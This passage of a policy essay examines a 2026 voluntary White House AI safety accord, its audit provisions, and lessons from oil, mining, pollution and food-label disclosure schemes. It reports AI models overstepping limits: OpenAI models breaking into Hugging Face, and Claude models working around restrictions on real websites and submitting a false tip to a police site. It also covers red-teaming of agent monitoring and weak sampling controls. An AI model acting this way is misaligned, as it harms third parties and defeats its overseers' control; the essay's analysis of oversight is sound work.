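| What may the auditor see? | Nothing specific | Access to unreleased models, internal records and staff |
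| What becomes public? | The roadmap for technical controls | The auditor's name, the scope of the work and the findings |
| Who sets the standard? | Each company sets its own minimum, and the six meet regularly to agree on best practices | Whether anyone else can reject a weak standard |
| Does civil society have a seat? | No | Whether the companies will consult anyone outside |
| What follows a bad finding? | The company fixes the problem | How quickly, and whether a release has to wait |

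Avani Desai, the chief executive of Schellman, a firm that sells this kind of assessment, is worried about the choice of auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality, because the accord doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai's examples include a firm assessing controls it helped to design.

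Desai has an obvious interest, since stricter accreditation requirements would favour firms that are already accredited. The argument is still sound, and a version of it has been part of American law on financial audits since 2002. At a listed company, an independent committee of the board must hire the auditor and set its pay, and the auditor may not design the accounting systems it checks. The accord includes a similar committee but doesn't make it responsible for choosing the auditor.

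The accord's phrase "auditor or evaluator" lets a company choose between two quite different services. An evaluator might spend weeks trying to make a model misbehave, while an auditor in the accounting tradition would look at who approved what and whether the records show that staff followed the procedure. Desai thinks a good assessment needs both kinds of expertise and that neither automatically qualifies someone to judge every aspect of an AI system.

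Some of the evaluators who know these systems best also have working relationships with the companies. METR, for instance, tests models and offers to help developers write their safety frameworks. Excluding all such evaluators would lose valuable experience, but readers of an assessment should know about the relationship. Desai suggests that assessors disclose their commercial ties before they start.

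### Controls that work "as intended"

The auditor is to assess whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". The accord doesn't specify whose intention counts, which could greatly affect the result.

Suppose a company decides to have staff review 1% of the sessions in which a model uses the internet. In one month, the model breaks into someone else's system in 20 of 10,000 such sessions. An auditor confirms from the records that staff reviewed 100 sessions chosen at random, and reports that the control is operating as intended. Yet the chance that the reviewers saw none of the 20 break-ins is about 0.99²⁰, or 82%.

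These numbers are invented, but a control can work exactly as its designers planned and still be far too weak. A stricter auditor could take "intended" to refer to the control's purpose, which is to stop models from hacking things, and would then fail the same company. The text supports either reading, and a company that picks its own auditor will have some idea beforehand which one the auditor will use.

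The accord asks the companies to ensure that hacking doesn't happen, which is firmer than anything else in the first layer. This gives an auditor an outcome to check as well as a procedure, but checking it would require the company's internal records, and the accord doesn't promise access to them. Trump told reporters that it was "very hard" to have someone come and "get into these models" because they are so complex. He seems to have meant this as an argument for self-policing, but it also applies to the audits he had just endorsed.

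### Who will learn what the auditors find

The accord is supposed to give the public confidence in the technology, but it entitles only people inside the company to see the auditor's findings. The timetable does not require companies to send the findings to the task force either. The accord therefore provides for less disclosure than either the 2023 pledges, which called for public reports on new models, or the Illinois audit law, which has rules on publishing the results.

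Full publication could help attackers, but Desai asks only that reports state clearly what the assessors examined, what they left out and which important problems they found. A customer who reads only that a developer "passed an independent audit" may assume the audit covered risks that the auditor never looked at.

Lawsuits could discourage openness. After OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a legal advocacy group and a law firm filed a class action that accuses OpenAI of breaking a law against unauthorised access to computers. They argue that OpenAI cannot defend itself by saying the model acted on its own, Duball reports. Anthropic has warned prospective investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". A written audit that identifies a weakness could become evidence against a company that was slow to fix it, so a cautious lawyer might prefer a narrow audit. But the risk of lawsuits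 also gives companies a reason to find their weaknesses before they hurt anyone. It is too early to know which effect will be larger.

### A start, or the end of the matter

Those who welcomed the accord disagreed about how much it settled. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and Basu thought Sacks was treating the matter as settled. Amodei and Zuckerberg each called the accord "a start". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considered it a positive step in many ways but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

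Speed is probably the best argument for the accord. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies instead of regulating them. Congress had reached an impasse, and Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, said that advances in the technology had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of an earlier House task force on AI. Six companies agreed to the accord at a single meeting, and if they keep to the timetable, they will all have auditors three months later, which is faster than most laws move. Companies can also revise a voluntary standard within weeks when a new danger appears.

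Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that only "robust legal liability, regulation" and a change to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Pascal thinks this race pushes the companies to make unsafe decisions and that the American public suffers the consequences.

The accord does not limit how fast companies race to develop frontier AI, or set a level of risk at which they must stop. Before the meeting, some of the companies' own leaders, most prominently Amodei, had suggested slowing frontier development. Under the accord, an auditor can report that a company is moving too fast for its safeguards, but the company can accept the finding, start work on a fix and release the model anyway.

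The government's role is still vague. On the day of the signing, Trump said he planned to create a 10-person board to oversee AI safety (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026), but the commitments listed in December don't mention such a board. If it could see the audits and question the auditors, some of the gaps in the table would matter less.

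### Whether auditors can keep up

Even a well-chosen auditor with full access might not know what to test. According to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* in Scientific American, frontier models are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

OpenAI had already faced this problem with GPT-5.3-Codex. It had no definitive test of the model's independence, so it relied partly on its own experts' judgment. An outside auditor could have confirmed that the experts met and recorded their reasons, but not that their judgment was correct.

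Timing is another problem. Financial auditors examine a year that is over, while an AI company may change its model several times during an audit, so the report can be out of date when it arrives. More frequent testing would help. Desai describes a new service from AIUC, which certifies AI agents, and the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants. It combines an established way of examining a company's controls with technical tests that the assessors repeat every quarter. The design is sensible, but a quarter is still a long time in this industry, and testing more often doesn't help if the test measures the wrong thing.

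Johnson's remark about obsolete proposals also applies to audits. If the technology changes too fast for legislation, it will probably also change too fast for a list of controls that an auditor checks once a year. Audits are still useful for basic questions that stay the same when the model changes, such as whether a company keeps complete records and how soon it notices an incident.

### A false tip to the police

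Ten days after signing the accord, Anthropic published a report directly relevant to the promise about hacking and unintended access. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) disclosed that Claude, the company's AI model, had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal work, including some sites belonging to US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic had already reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own, according to Mascellino.

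In one case in July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, which marked it as spam. The police called Anthropic's two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* and The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (both October 2026).

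Anthropic described the impact of the incidents as minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. That is a real change in conduct, and probably an inconvenient one, since a model that will work on the internet is harder to test without it. The suspension doesn't cover other internal work, where some of the incidents took place. Nothing suggests that the accord prompted the report or the suspension. The incidents alone were reason enough, and Anthropic had been publishing similar reports before it signed.

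The delay is more troubling than the tip, because a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. The accord sets no time limit for detecting an incident and doesn't require a company to tell the people affected. SB 53 would probably not have helped, since nobody was hurt and the tip wasn't close to causing a catastrophe. Haiku 4.5 is also a small model from 2025, so a company that applied the accord's controls only to its most capable models could have missed the incident.

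The public also has to take Anthropic's word that the list of incidents is complete. An auditor with access to the company's records could search them for incidents that staff overlooked and measure how long the company takes to notice incidents. Such access is possible when a company agrees to it. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its AI agents, and OpenAI has since widened that monitoring, according to METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* and OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (both October 2026).

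## What carries over from oil and mining to AI

The auditors that AI companies are now hiring won't have a treasury's books to compare with the companies' own. AI differs from oil and mining in other ways too, but the fields share some failures.

| Case | Who checks? | Civil society's part | Box-ticking? | Did conduct change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EITI members in general | Contractors match two sets of books, and the EITI assesses the country | Committee seats, often with little influence | Common | More disclosure, probably more revenue; corruption disputed |
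| Nigeria | Independent auditors, who also work out what companies owed | Seats on the agency's board | Limited, since the audits found real debts | Some companies paid; the state oil company often did not |
| Azerbaijan | Outside firms, and the EITI until 2017 | A seat without independence | Yes, in the treatment of campaigners | Brief concessions |
| Kimberley Process | Member governments | Observers whom governments could overrule | Campaigners said so | Disputed |
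| Laws on oil and mining payments | Home-country regulators | Pressure from outside | Possible where companies can combine payments | Payments rose, new investment fell |
| AI pledges of 2023 and 2024 | Nobody officially; researchers scored some companies | No guaranteed part | Common | More frameworks, little proof of safer conduct |
| Transparency Index | Researchers, who judge detail but not truth | Academics do the scoring | Possible | Some companies disclosed more |
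| Hiroshima reports | Nobody | Encourages companies to report | Likely | Better coordination inside companies |
| State and EU laws on AI | The attorney general in California; the EU can test models | Can report suspected breaches | Too early to say | Too early to say |
| White House accord of 2026 | Auditors whom the companies hire | None | Too early to say | Too early to say |

In both fields, getting documents published has been much easier than changing anyone's behavior. In oil and mining, the clearest changes in conduct came when the law was involved, as with the Nigerian levy and the European and Canadian payment rules, and the AI record does not yet include a change as clear as these.

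However, transparency tends to fail at a different stage in AI. Nigeria's auditors established that companies owed money, but the government failed to collect most of it. With AI, outsiders seldom manage to establish the facts. A tougher enforcement agency is the obvious remedy in Nigeria, but it would achieve less with AI companies until someone can check what they say.

Both fields also have schemes with definitions so narrow that they can report good results while the harm people worry about continues. Good Governance Africa considers the Kimberley Process a success at its stated aim, but that aim covers only diamonds that finance rebel movements, so it excluded the Zimbabwean army's killings at Marange. IPIS's *Why the Kimberley Process is not the answer* argues that the scheme does more to conceal problems than to resolve them. California's definition of a critical safety incident similarly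 left out the attack on Hugging Face.

### Five differences between the fields

Countries join the EITI and, according to its *Our mission*, commit to disclosure. A country that joins can require every oil company on its territory to report, but an AI developer's signature covers only that developer. Voluntary disclosure is therefore less likely to work for AI, because a rival can refuse to sign or leave when the demands grow. Publish What You Pay points out that Chevron stopped supporting the EITI the year after the EITI defined its expectations of companies.

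Companies are easier to bind later than countries are, though. Nobody could make Azerbaijan stay in the EITI, whereas California turned safety frameworks from a promise into a legal duty within two and a half years of the first White House pledges. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that voluntary AI standards already carry some legal force in the United States, because courts judge negligence by what is reasonable, not only by what is usual. They cite a 1932 case in which the court found that operating a tugboat without a working radio receiver breached the duty of care, even though this was common practice. If careful developers publish what they test for, a court might hold a careless one to a similar standard.

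The second difference is that most safety claims come from one party, whereas a payment involves two. This makes AI disclosure less likely to work, and it is probably the most serious of the five differences.

Payments are also easier to measure than risks. Experts can agree that a company paid $100 million and still disagree about whether a model could help someone build a weapon. That makes AI disclosure less likely to work for now, but financial accounts were not always comparable either. Congress gave the SEC the power to set uniform accounting standards in 1934. *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2002) reports that companies didn't have to disclose which accounting policies they used until 1963, and that it took 40 years to create a body that could set authoritative standards. AI developers can already report comparable information on simpler matters, such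 as when a test took place or how long they took to notice an incident.

An EITI report can be useful even when it is two years late, because a company can still pay an old debt. But if an AI model has already helped someone cause a disaster, a report comes too late for the victims. Disclosure is therefore less likely to prevent the worst harms from AI unless it comes before the model's release, and even that may be too late if the company has been using the model internally for months.

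On balance, the small number of frontier AI developers makes disclosure more likely to work. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that international governance can focus on 5 to 10 of the biggest companies, and that many steps in the AI supply chain involve only one to three. A single campaign group could read every system card that so few developers publish. Readers are also better prepared than in oil and mining. Journalists and researchers soon noticed Google's missing model card, while few Ghanaians had heard of their country's EITI. The drawback of having so few developers is that auditors will depend on a handful of clients and many of the best-qualified experts work for the developers.

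### A second record for a safety test

Suppose a system card states that the developer tested a model's ability to break into computer networks. The test took place on 3 March, the model succeeded in 10 of 500 attempts, and the developer released it on 24 March. Three records might help outsiders check this claim, as a ministry's receipt helps them check a mining company's payment.

| Second record | What it could confirm | How it could mislead |
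|---|---|---|
| An outside evaluator's log | The date, the version tested, and the number of attempts and successes | The developer may have supplied a different version of the model |
| A filing with a regulator before release | That the developer was already claiming this result before the release | The developer wrote the filing too |
| A confidential report from staff | Results that the developer left out | Staff may be afraid to speak, or may know only part of the story |

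The evaluator's log is the closest thing to a receipt. Suppose it also shows 10 successes in 500 attempts, but on a version of the model dated 1 March, while the released version is dated 20 March. The developer explains that it trained the model further in between. This may be innocent, but someone now knows that nobody tested the released version and can ask for another test.

The filing with the regulator is weaker than it looks, because the developer supplies both documents. It would still stop the developer from inventing a test afterwards, and a penalty for false filings would give the developer a reason to be careful. Staff reports are valuable for finding omissions, but a lack of reports doesn't show that nothing is wrong.

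Aviation has a way to make such records routine. Aircraft software must meet standards that require documentation and traceability throughout its life, and Kierans and colleagues note that this lets the authorities audit it. An AI developer could similarly link every published result to a stored log, a date and an exact model version.

Even a perfect match would not show that the test was hard enough, just as matching books don't show that a mining company paid all it owed. A competent outsider still has to judge the test.

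### An experiment on who hires the auditor

An outsider could also rerun some of the tests, and there is good evidence from pollution auditing that this kind of check works. The Indian state of Gujarat required highly polluting plants to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. An audit firm could work for the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and it could lose its certification for inaccurate reports. But plants often paid less for an audit than the measurements would have cost, which suggests that auditors skipped some of them.

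*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment on 473 of these plants. Half kept the existing system, and the researchers made four changes to it for the other half.

1. They assigned auditors to plants at random.
2. They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
3. They sent a technical agency to repeat a random 20% of the readings without warning.
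4. In the second year, they tied auditors' pay to their accuracy.

Under the existing system, auditors falsely reported that a plant met the standard 29% of the time. The changes cut this by 23 percentage points, to about 6%. The same auditors reported more truthfully at plants under the new rules than at the other plants they audited at the time, so the difference came from their incentives. The plants under the new rules then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties from the regulator, cut it most.

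Duflo and colleagues can't tell which of the four changes mattered most, and they caution that the results may not apply to other sectors. A smokestack is also easier to measure than an AI model. Still, their randomised experiment measured whether an auditing reform changed the conduct it was meant to improve, and no study of the EITI or of AI disclosure has evidence that strong. The White House accord resembles the system that failed in Gujarat, because each developer hires its own auditor and nobody has to repeat the auditor's work.

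Repeating even a modest share of a developer's tests can reveal false results. Suppose a developer publishes 40 test results and misstates 4 of them. If an outsider reruns 8 chosen at random, the chance that all 8 were reported accurately is (36 × 35 × … × 29) / (40 × 39 × … × 33), or about 39%, so the chance of picking at least one false result is about 61%. The outsider would have to allow for random variation, because a model doesn't perform identically each time.

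### When disclosure rules get better

Disclosure rules usually start weak. The companies that must disclose know what it will cost them and are easy to organise, while the people who would benefit are scattered. In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) studied 18 disclosure policies, 15 of them American, to find out why some nevertheless improve. They conclude that rules tend to improve when some of the disclosing companies benefit from them, when the users of the information are organised, or both.

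American food labels had both kinds of support. Some manufacturers wanted a single national label to avoid a patchwork of state rules, and some hoped to sell more healthy products. Congress passed rules on the finances of labour unions in 1959, but they had little support of either kind and barely improved in decades. A 1999 proposal to make hospitals report medical errors never became a national rule. Doctors and hospitals opposed it, and the large employers who might have fought for it set up their own groups instead.

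AI seems fairly well placed by this standard, although Fung and colleagues wrote long before frontier AI existed. Anthropic and, more recently, OpenAI have supported laws that would bind their rivals, as the early endorsers of the EITI did. Companies also dislike the prospect of different rules in every state. On the users' side, watchdogs such as the Midas Project read the frameworks closely. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Plugging the AI transparency gap* (2025) describes a coalition of investors and civil society groups that has pressed technology companies for better AI disclosure since 2022.

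The time disclosure takes to work is more worrying. Most improvements in American financial reporting followed a scandal or a crash. In *Disclosure Dilemmas*, an essay on the 2023 White House pledges, Graham warns that disclosure can take years or decades to produce safer products. Investors could survive 40 years of poor accounting standards, but there may not be that much time for trial and error with frontier AI.

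Disclosure is also unsuitable for some problems, however good the rules are. Fung and colleagues give the example of leaded petrol. Congress could have required a label and let drivers choose, but some communities would then have had more lead in the air than others, and lead can damage children's brains. Congress banned it instead. Disclosure suits risks where it is acceptable for some people to be safer than others. By that test, it is a poor main defence against a model that could help cause an epidemic, since the victims would include people who never used the model and had no say in its release. The Seoul promise not to deploy a model above a set level of risk was closer to a ban.

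### Three gaps in the rules on training data

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of research to AI. It examines rules on training data, including California's AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish summaries of the data they used. It finds three gaps, all with counterparts in oil and mining.

The first gap is between a rule's goal and the disclosure it requires. An author who wants to know whether a developer trained a model on a particular book learns very little from a general summary of the training data. The author would need a way to ask about that book, which no current rule provides. The early EITI's revenue totals were also too general for people with specific questions.

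The second gap is enforcement. AI policymakers often cite food labels as a model, but when American regulators sampled products at random in 1994, they found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. They later gave up on random sampling. So even a rule with strong political support can leave the public with unreliable information. AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it, and Shen and colleagues expect the state to rely on a general consumer law with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. A developer that discloses fully may face a copyright lawsuit that costs far more, so breaking the disclosure rule could be cheaper.

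Finally, disclosure may not change companies' behaviour as intended. After the United States required food makers to disclose sesame, an allergen, more products listed it as an ingredient, partly because companies were less likely to be punished for listing too much than too little. An AI developer could similarly list every conceivable risk in its system card, which would protect the company without telling readers which risks are serious.

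### Why oil may be the wrong industry to learn from

Campaigners wanted the EITI to expose theft. Officials knew where the money went but citizens did not, so publishing the figures could help. An AI developer may not be hiding anything comparable. It can test its model honestly, publish everything and still be wrong about what the model can do, because disclosure can't reveal what nobody knows. If ignorance is the main danger, the EITI's mixed results on corruption are irrelevant, and AI companies should learn from industries that made dangerous machines safer.

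The closest published comparisons are with aviation and nuclear power. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) examines both industries, where industry groups have been key to improving safety. Companies in these industries have a strong reason to help each other, because one crash or meltdown can frighten the public away from all of them. A scheme designed to shame companies could do harm if it made engineers reluctant to record near misses.

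This objection is right about much of the technical problem. But AI developers also have reasons to be less than truthful, especially when a rival is about to release a model, and the evidence from oil and from Gujarat's factories is useful here. Aviation and nuclear power are also rather favourable comparisons, since Simpson and colleagues chose industries where voluntary groups had helped. Those groups worked alongside regulators who could ground an aircraft or shut a reactor. Nuclear power has had box-ticking too. Kierans and colleagues cite research which found that Japan's system before the Fukushima disaster encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge despite formal compliance.

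Carbon trading may be a more hopeful comparison. When the European Union began its scheme in 2005, it issued too many permits and prices crashed. Regulators later tightened the cap, and the World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) reports that emissions covered by the scheme have fallen by roughly 47%. A scheme that starts weak can still succeed if someone has the power to tighten its rules. However, carbon dioxide is much easier to measure than the risk from an AI model, and a binding cap is much stronger than disclosure.

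### What this implies for AI disclosure

In the table, "well supported" means there is good evidence from another field and the same reasons plausibly apply to AI. "Suggestive" means several cases point the same way but have other possible explanations. "Conjectural" means the idea is reasonable but nobody seems to have tested it.

| Area | Design | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Checking | Have someone other than the developer choose and pay the auditor, and recheck a random sample of results | Well supported |
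| Checking | Keep an outside record of every published safety test | Conjectural |
| Civil society | Give independent groups a way to trigger an investigation, as well as a seat | Suggestive |
| Civil society | Let a few vetted outsiders read confidential audits on the public's behalf | Conjectural |
| Box-ticking | Check whether a report is true separately from whether it is complete | Well supported |
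| Box-ticking | Require companies to report near misses as well as disasters | Suggestive |
| Follow-up | Send findings to a body that can compel a response by a set date | Suggestive |

The first recommendation would be fairly easy to adopt. The six companies that signed the White House accord could pay into a common fund, and a body they don't control could assign the auditors at random. Companies would object that an auditor chosen this way might not understand their systems or keep their secrets. The body could largely address that objection by drawing from a short list of qualified firms.

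The evidence on civil society is weaker because it comes mostly from a few dramatic cases. Azerbaijan and the Kimberley Process suggest that giving civil society groups a seat achieves little if the government can control or ignore them. AI developers can't stop a campaign group from opening a bank account, as a government can, but they control access to their models, which could make outside experts reluctant to criticise them.

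Deciding in advance who should act on each disclosure helps with follow-up. U4's *EITI and pathways to improve natural resource governance* concludes that no single route from disclosure to better results suits every country. AI probably needs several routes as well. For example, reports of security flaws should go to people who can fix them quietly, and reports of broken promises to a regulator or the press.

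Researchers could also avoid a mistake that has weakened the study of the EITI. Rustad and colleagues argue that an evaluation must make clear which goal it is measuring. It also needs figures from before the change. Until the six companies appoint their auditors, anyone with access could still record how quickly each company detects incidents and how often it delays a release over safety, and collect the same figures from Amazon and Microsoft, which did not sign. Eight companies are too few for firm statistical conclusions, but without those records it will be even harder to tell whether the auditors changed anything.
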